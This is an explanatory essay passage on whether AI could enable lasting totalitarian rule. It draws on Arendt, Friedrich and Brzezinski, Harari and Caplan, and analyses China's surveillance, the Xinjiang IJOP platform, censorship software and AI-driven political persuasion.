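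Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) reply in *Spirals of Delusion* that dictators lack honest information. Democratic governments learn from elections, opposition parties and a free press when a policy is failing. In a dictatorship, people hide their opinions, and officials report what their superiors want to hear. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built an online system for reporting outbreaks. When a similar disease appeared in Wuhan in late 2019, local officials did not use it. They punished the doctor who first reported the illness. They also kept announcing "no new cases" until important local political meetings had ended, and more computing power in Beijing would not have corrected those reports.

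Farrell and colleagues think that machine learning could make matters worse. Software trained on arrest records to identify dissidents reproduces the prejudices of the police, but its results seem objective and nobody can safely point out the mistake. A formal model in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine* gives another reason why dictators make bad decisions. In the model, repression makes the consequences of losing power worse for a dictator, so he comes to value loyalty above competence in his subordinates, who are then less likely to prevent his mistakes.

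Fear can even make censorship software less accurate. The political scientist Eddie Yang found that its accuracy fell as repression increased, because people who censor themselves leave few examples of forbidden speech for it to learn from. Training it on more data from Chinese social media barely helped, as Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023) explains. Uncensored Twitter posts by Chinese-language users did help. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) adds that users keep inventing puns and euphemisms to evade detection.

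*The Authoritarian Data Problem* describes data from democracies as valuable to repressive governments elsewhere. Modern language models may have eased these governments' shortage of data, since training on text from around the world already gives a model a good deal of information about what Chinese citizens avoid saying. The model will still be slow to recognise newly invented code words.

Weber describes a partial answer to the problem of dishonest officials. Chinese leaders want live information from cameras and sensors so they no longer have to rely on reports from the provinces. A local official will find it difficult to play down a riot that leaders in Beijing can see on a screen. But cameras cannot show what people think of a policy if they are afraid to say it.

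Harari's argument is most convincing for facts that fear does not distort, such as a person's DNA, face or movements. Research on facial recognition supports it there, since political control and innovation went together in that industry. Beraja and colleagues found that companies that won police contracts after local unrest were producing about 49 per cent more software two years later, including products for ordinary businesses, and became three times as likely to begin exporting.

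The Soviet comparison is less convincing. Economic planners have to know what people want and how much factories actually produce, and people in a dictatorship have reasons to conceal both. AI also needs more than data. Feldstein judged in 2019 that the United States had better chips and algorithms than China, even though Chinese companies had more data.

### The resulting control would last

The economist Bryan Caplan took up the question of permanence in *The totalitarian threat*, a chapter published in 2008, ten years before Harari's essay. He argued that only a small part of the brutality of regimes such as Stalin's and Mao's had served to keep them in power, and that the rest was meant to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants. If he is right, a government could give up much of the violence and still survive. In a passage he quoted on Econlib (2008), Caplan estimated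 a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last at least another thousand, though he admitted that this involved a good deal of guesswork.

Caplan thought that earlier regimes failed to last partly because their leaders died and partly because freer countries offered an example of something better. War was another cause, as when foreign armies ended Nazi rule.

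On succession, Bet On It's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6* argues that revolutions bring fanatics to power but stable regimes attract cautious careerists, who greatly outnumber the fanatics after two generations. It calls China lucky that the pragmatic Deng Xiaoping followed Mao. Torigian (2023), in *A Hard Act to Follow*, agrees that the successions after Stalin and Mao brought more reform-minded leaders, but he studies the power struggles through which Khrushchev and Deng won their positions, and reform may have depended on who won them.

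Successors also do not always move in the same direction. In Democracy Paradox's *Minxin Pei Warns China Has Descended into Totalitarianism* (2026), Pei says China missed an opportunity in October 1987, when the reformer Zhao Ziyang might have gained the authority to make the country "less totalitarian and more authoritarian". Even then, Pei puts the chance of success below 50 per cent.

AI could affect who replaces a dictator, though it cannot keep him alive. In a passage from the 2008 chapter that he reproduces in Bet On It's *Genetic Engineering Is Reproductive Freedom*, Caplan suggested that a regime might use genetic testing to defend itself, since political orientation is partly heritable. Software that scans every party official's messages might screen out doubters more directly. It would work less well on ambitious people who know they are being monitored. A future reformer has every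 reason to sound loyal until he is in charge, and he would then also control the system that was supposed to stop him.

AI could do more to hide outside examples, because it makes censorship faster and cheaper. Recent experience in China suggests that some would still get through. In November 2022, ten people died in a fire in Ürümqi, and protesters believed that Covid restrictions were partly to blame. Despite censorship, the news reached Shanghai, more than 3,000 kilometres away, where crowds gathered and held up blank sheets of paper.

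Weber cites research showing that regimes which use digital repression last longer than those that do not. This is some evidence that digital repression helps regimes last, but governments with more money and stronger institutions are also better able to buy the technology. China's system is expensive to maintain. Local governments pay about 85 per cent of the country's domestic security costs, according to Pei, and a long economic slump would leave them with less money just as discontent grew. He does not think weaker surveillance alone would bring down the party, which could return to harsher methods.

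Better surveillance does not prevent bad judgement either. In 2024 tens of thousands of students in Henan province took up cycling 65 kilometres through the night from Zhengzhou to Kaifeng for breakfast. The authorities watched them for weeks with drones and cameras, failed to foresee how popular the rides would become, and then abruptly banned them. The rides were harmless, but Weber thinks the party could lose power if it made a similar misjudgement at a worse moment.

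A government that ruled the whole world, as in Caplan's scenario, would face no foreign armies and no freer neighbours. AI might help it watch its subjects, but it would still have to deal with its leaders' deaths and mistakes. It would also have lost the uncensored foreign data that made the censorship software in Yang's study more accurate.

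## Would AI-enabled control be totalitarian in the classic sense?

A government can have cheap and lasting surveillance without being totalitarian, because both classic theories define totalitarianism partly by what a government does to people. The hardest test case so far is Xinjiang, the region of north-western China home to about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. Since late 2016 the authorities there have combined mass detention with a police database that covers every resident.

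### Xinjiang's policing platform

A state-owned military contractor built the database, called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP). The fullest account of how it works is Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression*. The organization's researchers obtained the mobile app that officials use with the platform and had a Berlin security company reverse-engineer the app. They could not log in to the central system, so they learned more about what data it collects than about how it evaluates that data.

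Some of the data arrives automatically from checkpoints, cameras with facial recognition, electricity meters, petrol stations and devices that detect nearby phones. Officials type in the rest during home visits, including each person's blood type and political affiliation. The software links everything to the person's identity number and looks for departures from what it treats as normal, such as using too much electricity, staying abroad too long or buying petrol for a car registered to somebody else. The platform then sends an official to ask why, and the official picks a reason from a menu and decides whether the police should investigate further. Officials also evaluate the people on the platform's lists and send some to "political education" camps, which at their height held up to a million people.

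Little of this required advanced AI. Much of the platform appeared to follow simple rules of the form "if a, then b". It also needed a lot of money and labour. Feldstein (2019) reports in *How Artificial Intelligence Is Reshaping Repression* that Xinjiang budgeted $27 million for security-related investment projects in 2015, and over $1 billion for just the first three months of 2017. Tens of thousands of security agents staffed police stations every few hundred feet in targeted districts. He argues that a comparable system without AI would have cost far more, but he gives no estimate. Since 2014 the authorities had also sent 200,000 officials from government offices and state companies to visit families and watch them.

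The app monitors these officials too. It records their location when they file a report and scores their performance, which is one way to address the principal-agent problem. This monitoring did not make them diligent. One official told Human Rights Watch (2020) that his colleagues could not complete all the checks properly, so they asked leading questions. They would ask a villager whether he had been working in his fields and, when he said yes, record that everything was fine.

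The app and the leaked files describe the platform as it was between 2017 and 2019, and the repression has since changed form. Some camps appear to have closed, according to Human Rights Watch (2026), but hundreds of thousands of Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims remain in prison and mass surveillance continues. In June 2026, SBS News' *Satellite imagery reveals 'one of the largest detention campaigns since WWII'* (2026) described the detention facilities as still expanding. Courts are also still imprisoning prominent people. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026), published in December, reports that the ethnic Kazakh writer Zhengis Reskhan was sentenced to seven and a half years.

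### Precise repression and the objective enemy

If surveillance software worked as its sellers promise, it would find every real opponent and nobody else, and people who obeyed would be safe. In Arendt's terms this would be an unusually efficient tyranny, because people could still use fear as a guide to staying out of trouble. In one of Feldstein's scenarios, for example, a one-party government that cannot sustain mass arrests uses software to identify protest leaders, detains them selectively and monitors crowds so that the police can disperse them early. More accurate software would move such a government further from total terror.

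The authorities in Xinjiang used their software differently. In 2020 Human Rights Watch analysed the Aksu List, a leaked spreadsheet of more than 2,000 detainees whom the software had apparently flagged. The recorded reasons include being young, being "generally untrustworthy" and having studied the Quran in the 1980s. Police detained one woman over four calls from a foreign number, which turned out to be her sister's. Officials cited terrorism or extremism in only about a tenth of cases, and did not accuse even these people of violence. About four fifths of them were listed because of a relative.

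Detaining people for their age or their relatives comes close to persecuting an "objective enemy", someone a regime targets for belonging to a category. But most entries also mention something the person did, such as using Skype or travelling to another city. The app's criteria were mostly neutral between ethnic groups, and the platform tracked everyone in Xinjiang. Yet Human Rights Watch is confident that everyone on the list is Uyghur, and Uyghurs made up only 80 per cent of the local population. If officials had applied the criteria evenly, we would expect roughly 400 of the 2,000 names to belong to other groups. Whether ordinary behaviour counted as suspicious seems to have depended on the person's ethnicity.

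There are also signs of the random arrests that Arendt considered fully totalitarian. The official who described the leading questions said the police had first arrested people for sharing terrorist videos or funding a banned group. Later, he said, every locality had an arrest quota, "and so we began to arrest people randomly", including drunkards, lazy people and neighbours who argued. This is one man's testimony, but it matches the effect of arrest quotas in the Soviet Union in 1937.

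Residents could not easily protect themselves by behaving well. One former resident told Human Rights Watch (2019) that people did not know which phone content was illegal. Another former resident set off an alarm at a shopping mall a week after his release from detention. He protested that the police had let him go because he was innocent, and they advised him to avoid public places.

The camps fit Arendt's theory less well. She thought nothing prisoners did in a totalitarian camp affected their fate. The Aksu List suggests that officials in Xinjiang moved detainees to stricter areas for talking back and let some go home when they were ill. Re-education also assumes that a detainee can become loyal, whereas an objective enemy remains one whatever he thinks. But guards made detainees criticise themselves and repeat slogans against extremism and separatism. A government that tries to produce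 the right thoughts by drill is attempting something like total domination.

Arendt would also have expected the police to move on to new categories. In January 2020 the contractor behind the platform was building a similar one in Yinchuan, the capital of Ningxia, where many Hui Muslims live. It is unclear how the police there use it.

### The bracelet and the map

Harari imagines that North Korea might one day make every citizen wear a biometric bracelet that monitors what they do and say, along with their blood pressure and brain activity. If the sensors detected signs of anger when someone looked at a picture of Kim Jong Un, that person could be in a prison camp the next day.

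This revives the old police dream of finding out what people think, and Arendt's objection to the lie detector still applies. A jump in blood pressure shows that a person is agitated, but not whether he hates Kim or fears the bracelet. Harari could answer that a device worn for years would record each person's normal reactions, which a lie detector used once cannot do. But the software would also need confirmed examples of disloyal thoughts to train on, and fear makes those scarce, as it does for censorship software.

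Even a bracelet that read minds perfectly would fit awkwardly into Arendt's theory. Police who want to read minds are still looking for real opponents, and she considered that search the first and least totalitarian stage of their work. A ruler who could identify every hidden enemy would have no need to arrest anyone else. But Arendt also thought that a tyrant leaves his subjects their private thoughts, and the bracelet would take these away. It could destroy private life more completely than Stalin did while making punishment less arbitrary.

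Relationship databases are much closer to reality and resemble the map of everyone's connections that Arendt called the modern police dream. The Xinjiang app has a "Four Associations" category for people linked to a criminal case, to a fugitive, to someone abroad or to someone under special watch. Officials also investigate the relatives of anyone who has started using a new phone number. On the Aksu List, relationships and communications were the most common grounds for suspicion. But the platform may not cover the whole country. When it loses track of someone, officials can record that the person has left Xinjiang, and Human Rights Watch points out that a system connected to other provinces would already have that information.

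The police in Xinjiang also use their map for a different purpose than Arendt had in mind. She thought it would help a state erase people by finding everyone who remembered them, but the police mainly use it to get from one suspect to the next. Many families abroad have lost contact with their relatives but have not forgotten them, and the police records have even helped researchers trace the missing. The entry for the woman with the four foreign calls included the caller's number, and when Human Rights Watch rang it, her sister answered.

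### Persuasion without a doctrine

Harari thinks such harsh methods may often be unnecessary. Software that detects people's fears and cravings could sell them a politician as easily as a car, and elections could continue as "an emotional puppet show". Feldstein describes how a government might manipulate voters before an election it already intends to rig. It would recruit popular social-media accounts, send each group of voters tailored falsehoods and circulate fake videos of opposition candidates making inflammatory remarks.

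The evidence that tailored messages control voters is weak. The best-known case is Cambridge Analytica, which held 2,000 to 5,000 pieces of information on each of some 240 million American adults and worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. In *¿Tecnototalitarismo?*, Quer Cueto (2024) considers such techniques a danger to democracy but accepts that nobody has shown they decided the election.

Chatbots may be more effective. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, published in Science in December 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people discuss political issues with language models. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, while tailoring its arguments to the individual had a much smaller effect. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A government could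 therefore sway people without knowing each person's fears, though changing someone's opinion on one issue falls far short of controlling a population.

China's rulers still rely heavily on silencing people. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026: China* (2026) reports that the bullying of a 14-year-old girl in Jiangyou led to a large protest in August 2025. The government censored news of the protest and sent police with batons and electric prods. That April, the authorities had forcibly disappeared a man who hung three protest banners from an overpass in Chengdu. A Chinese company has exported some of the country's censorship technology to countries including Pakistan and Myanmar, according to documents leaked in September 2025.

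Manipulation alone would not meet Friedrich and Brzezinski's criteria for totalitarianism. Feldstein's scenario includes real opposition candidates, and the government has to flood the media with lies because it does not control them. The scenario also has no official doctrine, which Brzezinski still considered essential in 2010.

The answer is less clear under Arendt's theory. She thought the ideal subjects of totalitarian rule were people who cannot tell fact from fiction, and a steady supply of fake videos might produce many of them. But propaganda that only confuses or distracts people gives them no ideology to act on, so they may stay out of politics. That suits an authoritarian ruler better than a totalitarian movement, which needs people to take part.

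### China and the six features

Xinjiang is one region, and Friedrich and Brzezinski's definition applies to whole states. China clearly has three of their six features.

The single mass party is the easiest feature to recognise in China. The Communist Party has about 100 million members, roughly 7 per cent of the population, and controls the civil service, the police and the courts. Eight minor parties legally exist, but they all accept its leadership. In 2018 Xi Jinping removed the limit on presidential terms. The party also controls the armed forces, so China meets the criterion of a monopoly of weapons. The party's control of mass communication is nearly complete, which is enough to meet the definition, although protest slogans and banned videos still get through.

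Terror is partly present in China. In Xinjiang it reaches people who have done nothing against the state. Elsewhere the police mostly punish those who criticise the party or organise outside it, such as human rights lawyers, unregistered churches and the spiritual movement Falun Gong. Most other citizens can avoid arrest by keeping quiet. Friedrich and Brzezinski did not say how much of a country terror had to cover.

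Scholars can reasonably disagree about ideology. The party's constitution still names communism as the final goal, and its demands on private belief are growing. The Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* describes a policy of "Sinicization", begun in 2016, requiring religious and ethnic minorities to conform to the majority Han culture as the party defines it. A law giving this policy a legal framework took effect in July 2026. In 2025 the authorities reportedly detained a priest of an officially recognised church because they considered him "insufficiently loyal". The government is trying to remake some of its people, but it is less clear that the party still rejects existing society in the name of a perfect one, since much of its appeal rests on prosperity and national strength.

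The economy is the weakest match. The Chinese state directs banks, large state companies and, when it chooses, private ones. But since 1979 China has had something close to a market economy, in which firms make most of their own decisions about prices and production. The market even affects surveillance in Xinjiang. Under Mao, people had to stay where the state had registered them. Checkpoints now restrict people's movements according to how dangerous the authorities consider them, so workers considered less dangerous can travel to where employers need them.

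On a strict reading, China as a whole is not totalitarian, because the definition requires all six features together. Friedrich's later definition dropped terror, but the dispute about ideology and the economy remains, and better surveillance would not settle it. Using AI to manage the economy centrally, as Harari has in mind, would bring China closest to the definition.

### A new totalitarianism or a different kind of power

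Some writers conclude that the old definitions are out of date. Quer Cueto argues that a new "techno-totalitarianism" could emerge in which surveillance replaces terror, algorithms replace ideology and social networks replace propaganda. He reasons that terror was only a means to total domination, which twentieth-century rulers used because they had no better one, and that a regime that no longer needs it has come closer to its goal. He sees the conditions for such a regime in falling political participation, online groups that tolerate no disagreement, and people's habit of leaving decisions to software.

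He also points to China's social credit system, which rewards and punishes people and companies for their conduct. The official in charge of it in Shanghai hoped for a time when nobody would even dare to think of breaking trust. That ambition sounds like total domination, but the system consists largely of blacklists and local schemes, and the government has never given every citizen a single national score.

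Quer Cueto is right that Arendt regarded total domination as the goal, but his digital substitutes for the instruments of domination do much less than the originals. He compares the SS guards in the camps to cookies, the small files that websites use to track visitors, but cookies cannot imprison anyone. He admits that algorithms, unlike ideologies, offer no explanation of the world. Social networks that divide people into hostile tribes also hinder a ruler who wants everyone to react in the same way.

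In *The Threat of Postmodern Totalitarianism*, published in 2019 in the same journal issue as Feldstein's essay, the political scientist Larry Diamond made the narrower warning that advances in AI and other digital technology could lead to a new form of totalitarianism. His main example was China's growing surveillance and social control. This use of the word is easier to defend than Quer Cueto's because China has a ruling party with police and prisons. But applying it to China outside Xinjiang still stretches Arendt's meaning, since most people there can stay safe by obeying.

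Harvard professor Shoshana Zuboff thinks the comparison with totalitarianism is misleading. In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), she uses the term "instrumentarian power" for the power of companies that profit from predicting and steering behaviour. One example is the game Pokémon Go, which led players to businesses that had paid for the visits. She argues that totalitarian rulers used violence to possess people's souls, whereas those who hold instrumentarian power use prompts and rewards and do not care what people believe as long as they behave predictably.

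This description fits an advertising company much better than it fits Xinjiang, where the authorities care very much whether people are loyal. Zuboff's contrast with Arendt is also less sharp than it looks, because a company that conditions its users is aiming at a mild version of the Pavlovian reactions that Arendt described in the camps. The difference is in what happens to people who do not respond. A player who ignores the company's game loses nothing, whereas a Uyghur who switches off his phone too often may end up in a camp.

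Arendt later distinguished power, which comes from people acting together, from violence, which needs only weapons. She thought power normally wins, because even a despot depends on helpers who may desert him. In *Artificial Intelligence and Total Domination*, Roger Berkowitz (2022), who directs the Hannah Arendt Center at Bard College, quotes her one exception, robot soldiers, which might allow "one man with a push button to destroy whomever he pleased". He concludes that AI would greatly help authoritarian regimes that rely on violence, and he cites the financier George Soros, who argues that AI is neutral in theory but in practice favours repressive governments over open societies.

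Despite Berkowitz's title, the man with the push button is closer to a tyrant than to a totalitarian ruler like Hitler or Stalin. If his machines obey him, he has solved the principal-agent problem and needs neither a mass party nor a population that believes in anything. The movements Arendt studied had to organise millions of people because they could not rule without them. A ruler with robot soldiers could kill as many of his subjects as he liked without trying to control what they think.
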